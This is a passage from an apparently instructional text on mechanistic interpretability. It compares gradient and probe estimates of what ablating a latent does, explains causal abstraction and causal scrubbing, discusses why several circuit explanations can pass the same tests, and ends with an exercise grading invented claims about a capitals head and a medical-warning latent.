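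This limit applies to the observations, not to the researcher, who also has the network and can estimate the effect from its gradient, as in attribution patching. Guo and colleagues compare this estimate with the change that a linear probe implies and divide the gap into three parts:

- The output may be a curved function of the activation, so a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the one at each prompt.
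- The latent may vary together with things that the edit leaves alone, as in the example with two coordinates.
- When a researcher ablates a latent, the edit is largest where the latent is strongest, and the model may be unusually sensitive there.

The last part can be large because latents are rarely active. Suppose a latent has a strength of 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest. The output's slope along it is 0.5 on that prompt and 0 elsewhere. Ablating the latent lowers the output by 5 on that prompt, or by 0.5 on average. Multiplying the average strength of 1 by the average slope of 0.05 gives a drop of only 0.05.

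Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with eleven tasks such as naming capitals, IOI and subtraction. For example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical measure of importance selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent changed the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit to the activation was four times as large. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 on a standardised scale, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201. But Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, by a rule that required gradients to do better, so it only illustrates the problem.

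The comparison across many prompts is better evidence. It covers ablations of single latents that had some effect, and shows how often each method predicted whether the right answer would become more or less probable:

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe did worse than a coin toss mainly because it read only the last token. If the latent was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. But this doesn't fully explain the weakness. Probes that averaged over all positions largely avoided the problem, yet they still predicted the opposite direction from the gradient for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the type of probe.

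Gradients have limits too, and become less reliable as the steering step grows. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the gradient picked out the latent with the largest effect per unit of steering. It did so in all 28 for small steps, in 16 when the step equalled the latent's highest observed activation, and in only 5 when the step was five times that size. Guessing would be right in about 3. It is sensible to use activity to find candidates and gradients to shorten the list, and then to make the intended edit at its intended strength.

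### Testing a complete hypothesis

To explain how a model performs a task, a researcher needs to measure the effect of each latent or head and also test whether the parts work together as claimed. Causal abstraction is one way to test this. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, any algorithm or neural network can serve as a causal model. The algorithm explains the network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same consequences as making the matching change in the network.

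On IOI, for example, changing the position of the repeated name in a simple algorithm switches its answer from "Mary" to "John". Patching the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small switches the model's answer in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy, the score used for DAS, measures how often the algorithm and the model agree after such changes. In large models, researchers usually have to accept approximate agreement.

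*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) expresses activation patching, path patching, sparse autoencoders and steering within this framework. A hypothesis can therefore use either attention heads or autoencoder latents as its variables, and the same kind of test applies to both.

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a stricter test, which makes every replacement that a hypothesis permits. Suppose the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number in the input is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A's activations should be interchangeable because 5 and 8 are both above 3, but B's should not be, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its activation can come from any input. The algorithm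 works backwards from the output, makes random replacements of this kind at every step, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

On IOI, one could test whether the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. If so, their outputs should be interchangeable between sentences that repeat different names in the same position. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, an unrelated name lowered the logit difference by almost a third, so position alone would leave that much of the effect unexplained.

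Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The first part of the hypothesis covered which heads matter for the output, and the other two covered how two groups of those heads get their information. The first part recovered 88% of the performance when combined with the second, 84% with the third, and 72% when all three were combined. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements at once, so small errors add up. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the standard account recovered only 35%. A revised account, in which the heads can compare three consecutive tokens and use more information from the first layer, recovered 86%.

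A false hypothesis can still pass when two properties always occur together in the data, because exchanging activations cannot show which one a component detects. Leaving out parts that lower performance, such as the negative name movers in IOI, can also make an incomplete account look complete. In a later comment on the post, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that the method's main contribution was its negative results, which helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and recommends judging methods by their performance on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that the method had worked reasonably well on small models, including networks that do modular arithmetic.

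### Several explanations can pass

Even if a hypothesis passes every test, an incompatible one might pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR true. Even a single neuron can have more than one interpretation. If its activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when both are, a threshold of 0.25 gives "at least one" and a threshold of 0.75 gives "both".

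In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent readings each. They then searched for groups of neurons that could stand for the variables of two possible algorithms, and found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The 85 circuits are probably not all very different, since the count does not exclude circuits with unnecessary parts. But the 159 matches do exclude mappings already covered by a broader mapping, and they still include matches for both algorithms.

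Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more general problem. Causal abstraction needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition allows nonlinear ones too. Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted maps, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm matches any network.

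Roughly speaking, a powerful enough map can do the computation itself. If an activation differs for every input, the map can identify the input, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose an activation that produces the right answer. Linear maps prevent most of this, but they are justified only if the model represents the relevant variables linearly. Sparse autoencoders also rely on directions, so agreement between a latent and a DAS direction is not independent evidence that the representation is linear.

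In the dispute over dormant routes, Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly by arguing that an explanation need not be unique if it makes correct predictions or helps to control the model. Joshi and colleagues object that success on one test supports wider use only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. For example, if every harmful prompt in a benchmark contained the word "bomb", a direction for that word would predict refusals there as well as a direction for harmful intent would. Only the direction for harmful intent would also work on prompts about poison.

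Méloux and colleagues also discuss replying with stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out or to pass several kinds of test. Preferring the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, since it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. They also consider that uniqueness may be unattainable. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

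The problem may also shrink in large models that perform many tasks, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, while training one network on up to four logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. These results don't show how many explanations a typical language-model circuit has, but they are a good reason to write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit" and to look for prompts on which rival explanations predict different answers.

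### Grading two invented claims

Suppose a researcher studies how a model completes "The capital of France is", using the same sentence about Italy as the contrasting prompt, and writes the following:

| Sentence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Restoring head 14.3's clean output recovered 62% of the logit difference on 200 new pairs of prompts." | Supported | It names the intervention, the metric and the prompts. |
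| "The model therefore needs this head to name capitals." | Unsupported | Denoising tests whether the clean output is sufficient. Noising would be a start, with a check for backup heads. |
| "The head stores the capitals." | Unsupported | Earlier layers may retrieve the capital, and the head may only copy it. Path patching to its values could show where the information comes from. |
| "With all other heads ablated, this head and five others retained 90% of the logit difference, so they are the circuit for capitals." | Partly supported | The six heads are faithful on average under this ablation. The researcher has not tested their connections, the model's errors or other circuits. |
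| "The model recalls other geographical facts in the same way." | Unsupported | All the prompts are about capitals. |

The researcher could instead write that head 14.3 carries information that helps select the right capital on these prompts, and that a group of six heads retains most of the effect.

The second claim concerns a latent in a medical chatbot:

| Sentence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
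| "The latent was active on 47 of 50 new medical warnings and 2 of 50 recipes." | Supported | It reports the latent's activity on texts that the researcher had not used to describe it. |
| "It is a latent for medical warnings." | Partly supported | Recipes are too easy. Medical texts without warnings and warnings about electricity would be better tests. |
| "It is usually active when the model advises seeing a doctor, so removing it would stop this advice." | First half supported | Activity does not determine the effect of an edit. The researcher has to remove the latent and compare the result with random edits of the same size. |
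| "At five times its highest normal strength, it raised the share of answers with this advice from 12% to 80%." | Supported | It reports the effect of an edit at a stated strength. A random edit of the same size would show whether the direction matters. |
| "The model uses this latent to decide when to recommend a doctor." | Unsupported | The strength was far outside the normal range, so the edit may have opened a route that the model does not normally use. |

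To test the last sentence, the researcher could take pairs of similar questions, one about a serious symptom and the other about a harmless one, and swap only the latent's normal values between them. If the advice changes as predicted, the researcher should then patch the whole activation to check whether the latent's effect is part of what the model normally passes on. If the advice doesn't change, other latents may carry the same information, so the researcher should swap them together before concluding that the model makes this decision elsewhere.
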